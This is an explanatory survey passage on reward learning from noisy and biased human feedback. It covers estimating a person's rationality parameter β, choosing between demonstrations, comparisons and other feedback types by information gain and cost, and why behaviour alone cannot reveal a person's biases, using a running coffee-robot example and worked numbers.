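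After calibration, the system took five answers about a new, hidden reward function and calculated the probability of each of 1,000 candidate functions. Ghosal and colleagues then measured how much reward an agent would lose by planning with the average of these candidates instead of the true reward function. They compared the fitted β with a default of 1 and with the user's real β. The fitted value performed about as well as the real one, and much better than the default when users were very noisy. The simulated users followed the noisy-rational model exactly, which favours the method. However, a study with seven real people also found that fitting β helped with demonstrations.

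Calibrating a real person is harder, because she has to adopt someone else's wishes for a while. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the set-up for its simplicity. The coffee robot could ask its owner to imagine that only the tilt of the mug matters, but she might then judge tilt more carefully than she would for her own coffee. A chat system could easily find questions with known answers, such as who the president of South Africa is, but these would test the user's knowledge. She may know little about politics and still be very consistent about the tone she likes. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that a system could instead estimate β from feedback about the user's real, unknown reward by averaging over all the rewards she might have. It would then need another way to fix the scale, such as the convention on weights that they also use.

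### Why it is safer to guess too low

Ghosal and colleagues found in simulations that assuming too high a β did serious harm, while assuming too low a β made little difference to the agent's plans. They explain this with three propositions.

Their first proposition is that if a person never makes mistakes, her true reward function is among those that fit her answers best, whatever β the system assumes. This is too strong. Suppose the wide path is worth 1 more to the owner than the short one, and she always picks it. At an assumed β of 1, a difference of 1 predicts her choice with probability 0.73, but a difference of 3 predicts it with probability 0.95, so the wrong value fits better. The error arises because the proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula. A weaker claim holds. If she makes no mistakes, she always picks the option she values more, so a β that is too low won't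 make the robot prefer the short path.

The second proposition is that the system becomes more confident as the assumed β rises. At β = 0, her answers do not change its beliefs. As β grows without limit, the system rules out every reward function under which her choice was not the best.

The third concerns mistakes. If she picks an option that is worse than another by d, the probability of that choice under her true reward function is at most exp(−βd). When d is 1, this limit is 0.61 at an assumed β of 0.5 but 0.007 at an assumed β of 5, where a single mistake nearly rules out her true reward function.

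Several slips do far more damage. Suppose again that the robot starts with two equally likely guesses: the wide path is worth either 1 more to the owner than the short one, or 1 less. If her real β is 0.5, there is about a 13% chance that at least six of her ten answers will be wrong. If exactly six are wrong, the wrong guess is ahead by two answers, each of which multiplies its odds by exp(β), where β is the value the robot assumes. If the robot assumes β = 0.5, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the wrong guess. If it assumes β = 5, they are about 22,000 to 1.

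The robot favours the wrong guess in both cases, and three more right answers in a row would make it switch. But it has good reason to ask for more answers only when the odds are 2.7 to 1, not when they are 22,000 to 1. The next table shows what happens if the robot keeps asking similar questions until it is at least 95% sure, with the owner's real β fixed at 0.5.

| β the robot assumes | Lead it needs to be 95% sure | Answers needed on average | Chance of a wrong conclusion |
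|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 answers | 49 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 6 answers | 22 | 5% |
| 1 | 3 answers | 8 | 18% |
| 5 | 1 answer | 1 | 38% |

The robot learns the wrong thing if its β is too high. The advice to guess low still has limits, because a β that is too low wastes the owner's time, which matters when the owner will only answer fifty questions. Ghosal and colleagues also found that a β that was too low made the estimated reward values less accurate, even though the resulting plans were about as good. This inaccuracy matters when a system has to weigh this person's wishes against something else.

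Christiano and colleagues assume that one answer in ten is random, which gives some protection against a β that is too high because it limits how far a single answer can shift the odds. With six wrong answers out of ten and an assumed β of 5, this reduces the odds for the wrong guess from 22,000:1 to about 280:1.

### What a noisy teacher reveals

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that when several people can answer, the most reliable one is often not the best one to ask. A perfectly consistent person always picks the better option, whether it is slightly or far better. A noisier person makes more mistakes when the options are close, so the frequency of their mistakes shows how large the difference is.

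Suppose the robot already knows that the wide path is better, but not whether it is better by 1 or by 3. Out of twenty answers, a teacher with a β of 1 will get about five wrong if the difference is 1, and about one wrong if it is 3. A teacher with a β of 10 will almost certainly get none wrong in either case, and a teacher with a β of 0 will get about ten wrong in both, so only the first teacher's answers help the robot tell the two differences apart. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about players who receive recommendations in a game. As their β grows without limit, it becomes impossible to learn the size of their preferences from what they do.

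Barnett and colleagues turned this into a method for choosing teachers whose β values the system already knows. Before each question, the system calculates how far its beliefs about the reward would be from the truth, on average, after each teacher's answer, and asks the teacher with the lowest expected error. They tested this on a simulated restaurant recommender with 21 teachers, whose β values ran from 0 to 4, and 100 randomly chosen questions. Choosing teachers this way gave more accurate estimates of the reward than always asking the most reliable teacher, asking a random one, or always asking one with a β of 1. The method chose reliable teachers at first, to learn which features people liked, and noisier ones later, to learn how strongly people liked them.

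Part of this advantage depends on how Barnett and colleagues measured error. Their measure includes the overall size of the weights, which doesn't affect which restaurant ranks first. The recommender also could not choose its questions. Well-chosen questions can reveal how a perfectly consistent person trades one feature against another. If the owner still prefers the wide path when it takes five seconds longer, but not when it takes ten, the extra distance is worth between five and ten seconds to her.

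Noise is more useful when the system can't vary its questions like this. Freedman and colleagues describe such a case, the *hidden utility bandit*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between acting and asking a teacher. It never sees how much reward its actions earn, and each question carries a penalty. For example, a system recommends conferences to a student and can ask professors which of two types of paper is more relevant. One conference has mostly application papers and a few theory papers, and another has mostly benchmark papers. If application papers are worth 8, benchmarks 5 and theory 1, the first conference is better. If application papers are worth 6 instead, the second is better. The three types rank in the same order in both cases, so a professor who never makes mistakes gives the same answers and cannot help the system decide.

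The professors in this example are too extreme to show the benefit in practice. The noisy one has a β of 0.01, so he would prefer the application paper to the benchmark 50.75% of the time if the application paper is worth 8 and 50.25% if it is worth 6. Telling these two cases apart reliably would take about 100,000 answers. With a β of 1, it would take about two dozen.

To solve such problems, Freedman and colleagues' system tracks the probability of each set of rewards, simulates what might follow from each action or question, and picks the one with the highest expected long-term reward. In 20 simulated recommendation tasks, it got more reward when it could choose its teacher than when it got a random one. It also got more than systems that collected a fixed amount of feedback and then stopped learning, but those systems had to learn from the professor with a β of 0.01, so the comparison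 probably exaggerates the benefit of planning.

A robot with a single owner cannot choose between teachers, but it can get the same effect by choosing its questions. How often the owner makes a mistake depends on β multiplied by the reward difference, so even a very consistent owner will make informative mistakes on pairs that are close in value. To learn from these mistakes, the robot must already have a separate estimate of β. Otherwise the scale ambiguity returns, because five wrong answers in twenty could mean either that the owner has a weak preference or that she is careless.

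### Letting β vary, and admitting that it is uncertain

So far, each person has had one β for each type of feedback. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) instead calculates β as a weighted sum of information about the person or situation, such as age, education or experience with language models. The system learns the weights along with the reward. β can be negative for people who tend to prefer the worse answer.

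The scale ambiguity applies here too, since doubling every β and halving every reward gives the same fit. Liu and colleagues prevent this by fixing the weight of one item at 1 and learning the rest relative to it. They then fit the model by alternating between adjusting the reward with the β weights held fixed and adjusting the β weights with the reward held fixed. Each step is a well-behaved problem, but solving for everything at once is not.

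The method also calculates how uncertain the reward is, including the part that comes from not knowing β:

information about the reward = information if β were known − the part that a different β could explain equally well

The confidence interval widens when there is less information, so it accounts for uncertainty in the estimate of β. In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons, 95% confidence intervals contained the true reward between 92% and 95% of the time.

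Liu and colleagues applied this to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, whose 1,500 participants come from 75 countries. Compared with the baseline group for each item, β was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64, 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models, and only 0.009 higher for fluent English speakers. The paper reports all three differences as statistically significant.

That claim is weaker than it looks, because the calculation treats the 42,306 comparisons as independent. They come from only 1,500 people, who made about 28 each on average, and a person's age is the same in all of their comparisons, so the true intervals are probably wider. The model also assumes that everyone has the same reward function, so it would rate older participants as more reliable if their tastes were just closer to the average. Freedman and colleagues warn that β estimates may vary with education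 or cultural background in the same way, and that a system that relies on these estimates could ignore some groups.

A β based on a profile is also an average for similar people, so two users with the same profile get the same value. It could serve as a first guess for a new user until the system has calibrated her individually. The same method could also take account of the situation, for example by giving a lower β to answers about very long texts or answers given late at night, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

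Liu and colleagues did test whether the confidence intervals are useful when choosing answers. For each of 805 prompts, a language model wrote up to 128 answers. The usual approach is to pick the answer with the highest estimated reward. They instead picked the answer whose confidence interval had the highest lower end, which avoids answers that only look good because the estimate is uncertain. They compared the two approaches in four variants, each with five different numbers of answers. A separate reward model, standing in for human judges, gave the cautious approach higher scores in 17 of the 20 comparisons. In the simplest variant, the improvement was between 0.7% and 2.2%. These results support taking uncertainty into account. They do not show that letting β vary between people produced a better reward model than giving everyone the same value, because both approaches used the same reward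 estimates with a varying β.

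## Choosing which type of feedback to ask for

If the robot has an estimate of its owner's β for each type of feedback, it can predict how much a question would teach it before asking. The usual measure is *information gain*, the expected reduction in the robot's uncertainty about the reward:

information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits. Two equally likely guesses amount to 1 bit, four to 2 bits, and certainty to 0. The average covers every answer the owner might give, weighted by how likely the robot thinks it is. Suppose again that the owner values the wide path either 1 more or 1 less than the short one, with equal probability. Asking her to compare the two paths removes an average of 0.16 bits of the robot's 1 bit of uncertainty if her β is 1, and 0.72 bits if her β is 3.

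The gain also equals the robot's uncertainty about what she will answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it already knew her reward function. A good question is therefore one that the owner can answer easily but whose answer the robot can't predict. If the two paths are nearly identical, she would be guessing as much as the robot, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) criticise earlier methods because they choose the questions whose answers the robot is least sure of, without considering how easily the person can answer.

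The basic rule is to ask the question that offers the most gain for the user's time or effort. Jeon and colleagues point out that their reward-rational formula already gives the probability of each possible answer for every type of feedback, which is what this calculation needs. The rule accounts for only the next question, so it can miss one that is useful mainly because of what the robot could ask afterwards.

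### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Jeon and colleagues tested the choice between demonstrations and comparisons on simulated 25-by-25 grids of coloured squares. The reward function had one weight each for red, green and blue. The system asked ten questions about routes between set starting points and goals. The researchers repeated this for 50 reward functions and measured how much reward an agent would lose on four new grids.

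The first demonstrations were very informative, but later ones added little. Comparisons eventually gave a more precise estimate but needed more questions. A system that could choose between them asked for demonstrations first and comparisons later. Its final estimate was better than the one from demonstrations alone, and it needed fewer questions than comparisons alone.

An error-free comparison isn't guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining reward functions, while a demonstration can rule out far more. After a few demonstrations, most of the remaining reward functions rank the same path best, so another demonstration looks like the last one. They may still rank two worse paths differently, and the system can ask the user to compare those. These differences matter because they can change which path is best on a new grid.

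The set-up favoured demonstrations in two ways. The simulated user made no mistakes, so the system could discard every reward function that contradicted an answer. The selection rule also differed slightly from information gain, because it scored a demonstration by the average number of reward functions that would remain, but a comparison by the number that would remain after the less helpful answer. This understates the value of comparisons, though not by much when a comparison splits the reward functions nearly in half.

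*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) reports a similar order within a single feedback type, where a person picks from a set of candidate reward functions. Large sets worked best at first, but small, targeted sets were necessary later.

### Why the best type depends on β

Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are not always the best type of feedback to ask for first. They calculated the information gain of the best possible demonstration, comparison and emergency stop for simulated users in their grid world, giving each user the same β for all three. Demonstrations were the most informative type at high β, but comparisons were more informative at low β. The result at low β is surprising because a demonstration is a choice among far more options than a comparison.

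Suppose, for example, that there are twelve possible paths and the owner cares about only one, which is among the first four. The robot has four equally likely hypotheses. Under each hypothesis, a different one of these four paths is worth 1 and every other path is worth 0. For a demonstration, the owner chooses among all twelve paths. For a comparison, the robot shows her two of the first four.

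| | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she demonstrates one of the last eight paths | 58% | 26% |
| Information gain from a demonstration | 0.07 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Information gain from a comparison | 0.08 bits | 0.36 bits |

The last eight paths are worth 0 under every hypothesis, so the robot learns nothing if she demonstrates one of them, which she does more than half the time at β = 1. The robot can keep these paths out of a comparison, but half the time it will still show her two paths that she doesn't care about, and her answer will be random. A comparison can therefore never provide more than 0.5 bits, even if she makes no mistakes. A demonstration can provide up to 2 bits. The two types are equally informative at a β of about 1.2.

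The difference is larger when the owner's reliability depends on the type of feedback. If her hand is unsteady but she judges well, her β might be 1 for demonstrations and 3 for comparisons, which would make a comparison about five times as informative as a demonstration.

Accounting for the user's time can also reverse the order. At β = 3, a demonstration provides about 2.5 times as much information as a comparison. But if a demonstration takes her 30 seconds and a comparison takes 5, the comparison provides more than twice as much per second. This advantage shrinks as she answers more questions. Six comparisons fit into 30 seconds, but they cannot each provide 0.36 bits, because that would total 2.16 bits and the robot started with only 2 bits of uncertainty.

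Ghosal and colleagues analyse a more general version of this problem, in which the robot does not know which of several aspects of the task matters to the person. A comparison can test only one aspect at a time, so demonstrations become more attractive as the number of aspects grows. If only one aspect is in doubt, comparisons are better at every β. They conclude that designers cannot rely on the common practice of starting with demonstrations and fine-tuning with comparisons.

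### When the system assumes the wrong β

The system uses β twice, first to choose the question and then to interpret the answer. To test the two uses separately, Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated learners either the user's real β or a default value at each step, for four combinations in all. The table shows two of their tests.

| Real β for demonstrations, comparisons and stops | Default β | Where the real β helped most |
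|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 10 and 1 | 1 | Choosing the feedback type |
| 1, 0.5 and 0.1 | 10 | Interpreting the answers |

In the first test, the user was a hundred times as reliable with comparisons as with demonstrations. A system with the default β treated the two as equally reliable, so it missed the advantage of asking for comparisons. In the second test, the system with the default β mostly asked for demonstrations, which happened to be the user's most reliable type of feedback, but it greatly overestimated their reliability. In a third test, comparisons were the most reliable type and the default β was too high for every type. Using the real β to choose the type was very important in that test, and using it to interpret the answers also mattered more than in the first test.

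Ghosal and colleagues also tested selection in a study with seven people, using the same kind of grid. Each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions shown on screen. The experimenters deliberately made demonstrations difficult by running the game at six steps per second and having the marker keep sliding in its last direction if the participant did not press a key in time. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how long each path spent on each colour.

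For each of five reward functions, Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from participants' feedback on the other four, then tested how well the system could learn the remaining one. Using the estimated β instead of a default of 1 improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly. The improvement was clearest when the system could choose between the two types of feedback (p = 0.0001).

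This is evidence that people's real mistakes can make selection by β worthwhile, but the study's design favoured that method. The experimenters made one type of feedback much harder to give than the other, a difference that a system assuming the same β for both will miss. Participants gave all their demonstrations before any comparisons, so the system chose among answers it already had rather than deciding what to ask next. They were also pursuing rewards assigned to them. The calibration used 20 demonstrations and 20 comparisons per participant, four times as many answers as the system then had to choose from.

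Wrong beliefs about the reward can lead a robot to ask poor questions, just as a wrong β can. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from demonstrations in which the person neglected some feature, such as the distance between the mug and a bystander. A standard system treats the demonstrations as evidence about that feature and uses its first comparisons to correct the resulting mistake. The paper's robot instead discards what the demonstrations implied about the neglected feature and keeps the rest. It is then most uncertain about that feature, so the information-gain rule picks comparisons that test it.

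In simulations with a robot arm, this change improved the reward of the resulting paths by 13% after five comparisons and 11% after ten. It also significantly improved learning in a study with 12 people, who watched simulated paths and answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks. The robot chose each comparison based on the participant's earlier answers, but the feedback type stayed the same throughout. Merker and colleagues told the participants the goals and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't show what happens when the robot is wrong about which features a person neglected.

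### Allowing for questions that go unanswered

Information gain assumes that the user will answer. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, drop this assumption in a method called Adaptive Feedback Selection. They designed it for robots that have been given a task but lack information about the damage they might do along the way. In one example, a robot must cross a room without breaking vases. Breaking a vase on carpet counts as mild damage, and on a hard floor as severe.

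The robot initially assumes that none of its actions do any damage. It can ask for seven types of feedback: approval of its actions, approval with a note on how severe the damage is, corrections, corrections with such a note, a choice between two actions, demonstrations, and tracking of the user's gaze. It converts every answer into labels for particular actions (no damage, mild or severe). Each round then has four steps:

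1. The robot groups situations that have similar features, such as all those with a vase on carpet.
2. It picks a batch of situations to ask about, called *critical states*. It takes at least one from each group, and more from groups where the latest feedback differed most from what it had predicted.
3. It picks one feedback type for the whole batch.
4. If the user answers, it adds the new labels, retrains a model that predicts the damage from any action, and updates its record for that feedback type.

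The third step depends on two facts about the user. ψ is the probability that she will answer a request for a given type, and C is what an answer of that type costs her in time or mental effort. The robot picks the type with the highest score:

score = ψ / (V × C) + √(log t / (n + ε))

Here t is the round number, n is how often the robot has received this type of feedback, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero in the second term. The second term is a bonus for types the robot has rarely received, so that it doesn't settle on one type too early. V is the divergence between the labels from the user's feedback and the retrained model's predictions, averaged over the critical states.

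Anand and Saisubramanian call V the information gain of a feedback type and state that the robot picks the type that maximises it. But the formula divides by V, so a higher V lowers the score. Suppose corrections have a V of 0.5 and approvals have a V of 0.1, both with a ψ of 0.8 and a C of 1. The first term is 1.6 for corrections and 8 for approvals, so the formula strongly favours approvals despite their lower supposed information gain. V also starts at zero for every type, so the formula divides by zero in the first round.

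The simplest explanation is a misprint. If V were multiplied by ψ and divided by C, the first term would match the basic rule, with an allowance for unanswered questions. But the division may be intentional. Because V compares the labels with the model's predictions after retraining, a low V could mean that the model has learned the labels well. Anand and Saisubramanian describe this divergence in much the same way when they explain how they pick critical states. Dividing by V would then favour feedback types that the model learns from easily, but also types that only confirm what it already predicted, so V would not be a measure of information gain. Under either interpretation, V is calculated from the last feedback of that type the robot received, whereas information gain is a forecast for the next question.

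Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four simulated settings: a city with grass and puddles to avoid, the room with vases, a box-pushing task with hazard zones, and the Atari game Freeway. It did about as little damage as the alternatives, or less. The alternatives included always asking for the type that took the user the least effort, always asking for the type the user was most likely to answer, and selecting by β as Ghosal and colleagues do. Avoiding damage made the robot slower. In the city, its trips averaged 49 moves, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored damage and 51 for one that knew all the penalties in advance.

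In the experiments, no fixed order of feedback types worked best in every task. In the box-pushing task, the robot did less damage when demonstrations came before corrections, but in the room with vases the opposite order was better. This supports choosing the feedback type as learning proceeds, even if the exact formula is in doubt.

These results assume that feedback is always immediate and accurate when it arrives. The simulated users chose only among safe actions, so the tests could show little benefit from a method that estimates how often people make mistakes. The Freeway feedback came from recordings of real people's play and eye movements, but nobody was deciding whether to answer a request. ψ accounts for an owner ignoring a question but not for careless answers. Anand and Saisubramanian leave tests with users to future work.

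### Comparing individual questions across types

Anand and Saisubramanian's robot scores each feedback type as a whole. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) instead compares individual questions, since one comparison may be very informative and another useless. The system covers demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and yes-or-no approval. It samples paths the robot could take from its current position, calculates the information gain of each question it could ask about them, and finds the most informative question of each type. It then adjusts those questions' scores for cost and asks the one that scores highest.

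The robot's position matters because repeated demonstrations from the same place are nearly identical. In three of the four simulated problems, the system asked for one demonstration and then almost exclusively for comparisons. The fourth problem did not allow demonstrations, and the system asked for corrections in its first 14 to 18 questions before switching to comparisons. On average, it learned more accurately than systems that used only one type of feedback, and more accurately than one that always asked for three demonstrations followed by comparisons. Its advantage was clearest when the robot had to ask all 20 questions from the same position.

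Fitzgerald and colleagues set the cost of a demonstration at 20, a correction at 15, a comparison at 10 and a yes-or-no answer at 5. With these costs, the system asked for more yes-or-no answers. But it divides the information gain by the logarithm of the cost, which gives too little weight to differences in cost. A demonstration has four times the cost of a yes-or-no answer but needs only 1.9 times the gain to be preferred. The result also depends on the units. Converting the costs from minutes to seconds, for example, would multiply them all by 60, and a demonstration would then need only 1.2 times the gain. If a type has a cost of 1, the system divides by zero. Dividing by the cost itself would avoid these problems.

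The simulated teacher always gave the best answer it could find, and the system used a β of 20 for every type of feedback. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that real people's mistakes would affect each type differently. A mediocre demonstration may still be good enough to learn from, but someone who answers yes or no by mistake tells the robot the opposite of what they meant. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest using a separate β for each type and leave user studies to future work.

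### Fitting the choice to one person

A designer could combine the strengths of these methods by scoring each possible question as

ψ × information gain / C

with the gain calculated from the owner's own β for that type. Calibration can provide β, but the robot also needs her personal values of ψ and C. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that an expert sets these or that the robot learns them from earlier interactions, but they do not say how.

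ψ is the easier one to learn, because the robot can count how often she answers. It should not rely on a handful of requests, so it could start from other people's behaviour. Suppose other users answer 80% of requests for a correction, and the designer gives this the weight of ten earlier requests, eight of them answered. If the owner then answers only one of her first six requests, the estimate falls to 9/16, or 56%. As she receives more requests, her own behaviour counts for more.

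The count can mislead if she ignores requests only when she is busy. Anand and Saisubramanian treat ψ as constant across times and situations because they expect a more detailed version to be hard to estimate accurately. A robot that asked for corrections mainly at breakfast might conclude that she dislikes giving them. It would then ask for fewer and have little chance to discover its mistake. The bonus for rarely received types in their formula helps because it makes the robot try those types again from time to time.

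The robot could measure C by how long she takes to answer. Time is a poor measure of effort, though, if she finds one type physically tiring or another mentally demanding. Merker and colleagues compared workload ratings from their study with those from an earlier one, in which 12 other people had physically guided the robot through new demonstrations. The average rating for physical demand was 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Leaving out physical demand, the overall workload was similar, at 20.1 and 22.7. Someone who finds it painful to move the arm, or who finds comparisons tedious, may give very different ratings.

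The robot could also learn how much effort each type of feedback takes the owner by offering her a choice between one demonstration and several comparisons. If she is indifferent between one demonstration and four comparisons, a demonstration takes her four times as much effort as a comparison. A chat assistant could do the same with a written comment and several thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. But answering these questions also takes effort, so they are worth asking only if the system will use the answers many times. Ghosal and colleagues list learning the mental burden of each feedback type for each user as future work.

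Studies with real people have tested only parts of this rule. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to each participant, but they left out ψ and C and selected from recorded answers. Merker and colleagues' robot chose its questions live but could ask only for comparisons. Neither study shows whether people give better feedback, or are happier with the result, when a robot chooses feedback types to suit them.

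### Letting the user choose the type

The robot could avoid estimating ψ and C by letting the owner choose the feedback type. She knows whether her hands are full and which type she finds easiest. But she doesn't know what the robot is still uncertain about, so she may give a fifth demonstration that looks just like the first four when a single comparison would have resolved the uncertainty.

The robot can also learn about her reward function from her choice of feedback type. Jeon and colleagues call this choice a *meta-choice* and model it with two noisy-rational choices, first of a feedback type and then of an answer within that type. Each has its own β. A high β for the first means she is good at picking the type that leads to the best behaviour.

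Suppose the robot is about to carry the mug over the laptop, and the owner can let it continue, correct its path or press the stop button. Every available correction would still take the mug over the keyboard. The robot assigns a 50% probability that she minds this. The path is worth −3 to her if she minds and 0 if she doesn't. Stopping is worth −1 either way, because she gets no coffee. If she presses stop and every β is 1, the probability that she minds rises from 50% to 77% when the calculation includes only the alternative of letting the robot continue. It rises to 87% when the calculation also includes the option of correcting the path.

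Jeon and colleagues tested whether a robot can learn from a user's choice of feedback type. In a grid world with lava, a simulated user could correct the robot or switch it off. A robot that learned from this choice made better decisions in new grids than one that ignored it, and the advantage grew as the simulated user became better at choosing.

The method misleads the robot if the user chooses the type for another reason. In the mug example, the owner may have pressed stop because the button was on her phone and the arm was across the room. The robot should then stay at 77%, and the extra ten percentage points of confidence are unjustified. Jeon and colleagues found that when a simulated user picked the type at random, assuming a well-reasoned choice distorted the robot's beliefs considerably and led to worse decisions. When the user put some thought into the choice, misjudging how much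 had little effect on those beliefs. They advise ignoring the choice of type if the user seems bad at making it. They also suggest extending the model to include the user's effort, so that the robot could consider that she may have pressed stop because it was easier. This would again require knowing how much effort each type of feedback takes her.

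## Systematic bias that a noise estimate does not capture

Random errors tend to cancel out over many answers, but *systematic bias* doesn't, because it pushes a person's answers in the same direction every time. If the robot treats bias as noise, each further answer increases its confidence in the wrong conclusion.

Suppose the owner always underrates harm that comes later. The short path brings her coffee sooner, which is worth 1 to her, but it leaves the mug next to the laptop, where someone may knock it over an hour later. That risk is worth −2 to her, so the short path is 1 worse for her than the wide one. But when she compares clips, she counts only a quarter of the later harm, so the short path looks 0.5 better to her. At β = 1, she picks it 62% of the time.

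The robot is given the value she places on quick coffee. It starts by assigning equal probability to two values she might place on the later risk, -2 and 0. The table shows the probabilities it would assign after 100 answers, 62 of them for the short path.

| What the robot assumes about her | Odds after 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Random noise only, β = 1 | 26 billion to 1 for the wrong guess |
| Random noise only, β = 0.22 | Nearly 200 to 1 for the wrong guess |
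| β = 1, and she counts a quarter of later harm | 18 to 1 for the right guess |

If all the test pairs differed by 1 and half of them involved later harm of this kind, she would get 38% of that half right and 73% of the rest. That is 55% overall, so calibration would give a β of 0.22. If none of the test pairs involved later harm, the estimate would be 1 and the robot would trust her fully. A lower β only makes the robot reach the same wrong conclusion more slowly. Merker and colleagues' separate β for each feature would let the robot distrust her about later spills alone, but it wouldn't show in which direction she errs.

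Sliders have the same problem. If the robot averages her readings, its expected squared error is

error = bias² + variance / number of answers

She sees the short path as 0.5 better when it is 1 worse, so her bias is 1.5. If her answers also have a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the squared error is 3.25 after one answer and 2.26 after 100, and it can never fall below 2.25. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar trade-off in preference labels that a language model generates. It uses a small set of human labels as a check and gives them more weight when the generated labels appear more biased.

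### How far fitting β helps

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether a fitted β can make up for bias, using simulated users in their grid world. A perfect planner values each situation as follows:

value = the best action's (reward now + γ × expected value of what follows)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. Each simulated bias changes one part of this calculation:

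- A myopic user has a lower γ, so later rewards count for less. The coffee drinker above has a bias of this kind.
- A user with extremal bias pays attention to the most rewarding moment of a path and neglects the total.
- An optimistic user overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and a pessimistic one underestimates it.

The users then chose noisily, with a β of 1, according to these distorted values. Ghosal and colleagues again compared the default and fitted β, this time with an oracle that knew the exact bias. They measured regret, which is 0 if the resulting plan is as good as one based on the true reward and 1 if it is no better than acting at random.

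With demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret for myopic users and for users with extremal bias. For users with both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the oracle. The standard errors were about 0.1, so the fitted and oracle results may not really differ. In many other settings, the oracle did much better than the fitted β. For optimistic and pessimistic users, fitting β made almost no difference, and regret rose as the bias grew stronger.

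Calibration works only if the β fitted on one task also suits the next. For myopic users, the best β was nearly the same whatever their reward function. For optimistic users it varied more, so a value fitted on one reward function could be wrong for another. When users were strongly optimistic, no reward function let the noisy-rational model reproduce their behaviour.

The model could also fit a user's behaviour closely without identifying their reward function. With γ at 0.1, it matched the behaviour of extremely myopic users well, but almost every reward function fit that behaviour equally well.

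Bias also affects some types of feedback more than others. An optimistic owner may guide the mug over the keyboard because she is sure it won't spill, yet reject a clip in which it does. Ghosal and colleagues point out that wrong beliefs about what will happen don't affect comparisons of finished paths. A robot that detected this bias could ask for comparisons instead of demonstrations, but the researchers didn't test this with optimists. With myopic users, fitting β helped substantially for comparisons but hardly at all for emergency stops.

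### When a known bias is an advantage

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that a robot that knows a person's bias can sometimes learn more from them than from a perfectly rational person. They simulated eight departures from perfect planning, including ordinary noise, in 20 small random decision problems. With enough data, seven of the eight revealed more about the reward than perfect planning did, at some strengths. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses. Many settings made learning harder, especially the extreme ones.

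The advantage arises because perfect planners with different reward functions often act alike. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues gave a simulated driver one of four reward functions and varied how many steps ahead it planned. Identifying the reward function with certainty would have taken 2 bits of information.

| Steps the driver planned ahead | Information the robot gained |
|---|---|
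| 3 | 1.00 bits |
| 5 | 0.81 bits |
| 7 | 0.01 bits |

With seven steps, the driver merged between two other cars regardless of what she wanted, so the robot learned almost nothing. With three or five steps, she went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise.

Bias doesn't always help in this way. In the coffee example, an unbiased owner with the same β would have picked the wide path about 73 times out of 100, and those answers would have given the robot far stronger evidence than the 18 to 1 it could get from the biased ones.

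The robot also needs a model of the bias. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as merely noisy, the system sometimes ended up with worse beliefs than if it had ignored their behaviour. They used a fixed β of 10, so part of the damage probably came from overconfidence, which a fitted β would reduce. A roughly correct model of the bias often did better. Knowing the kind of bias but not its strength helped in many cases, and for myopia even a model with the wrong form of short-sightedness beat the noisy-rational one. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reaches a similarly optimistic conclusion. It bounds the error that a wrong model of the person can cause, with simpler versions for myopia and for false beliefs about how the world responds, and supports the bound with tests in grid worlds and a moon-landing game.

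Assuming the wrong kind of bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a system that assumed the student overvalues short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

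### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a robot can't discover its owner's biases just by watching her, however long it watches. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns her wishes into actions, mistakes included. Even if the robot could predict her behaviour perfectly in every situation, any reward function would fit that behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

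Three absurd explanations fit any user's behaviour. A user may want nothing and act as she does anyway. She may want exactly what she does at every moment, and so never make a mistake. Or she may want the opposite of everything she does, and so always choose the worst option.

The usual way to reject absurd explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this measure, the absurd explanations are among the simplest, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic explanation also has to specify every bias and its strength. Armstrong and Mindermann give several reasons to expect realistic explanations to be longer, but don't prove it. They do prove that reversing both the reward and the planner in a realistic explanation gives another explanation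 that is about as simple. The robot therefore can't use simplicity to work out whether its owner wants to protect the laptop or ruin it.

Opposite wishes can also produce the same ordinary behaviour. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident manner that he has the better hand.

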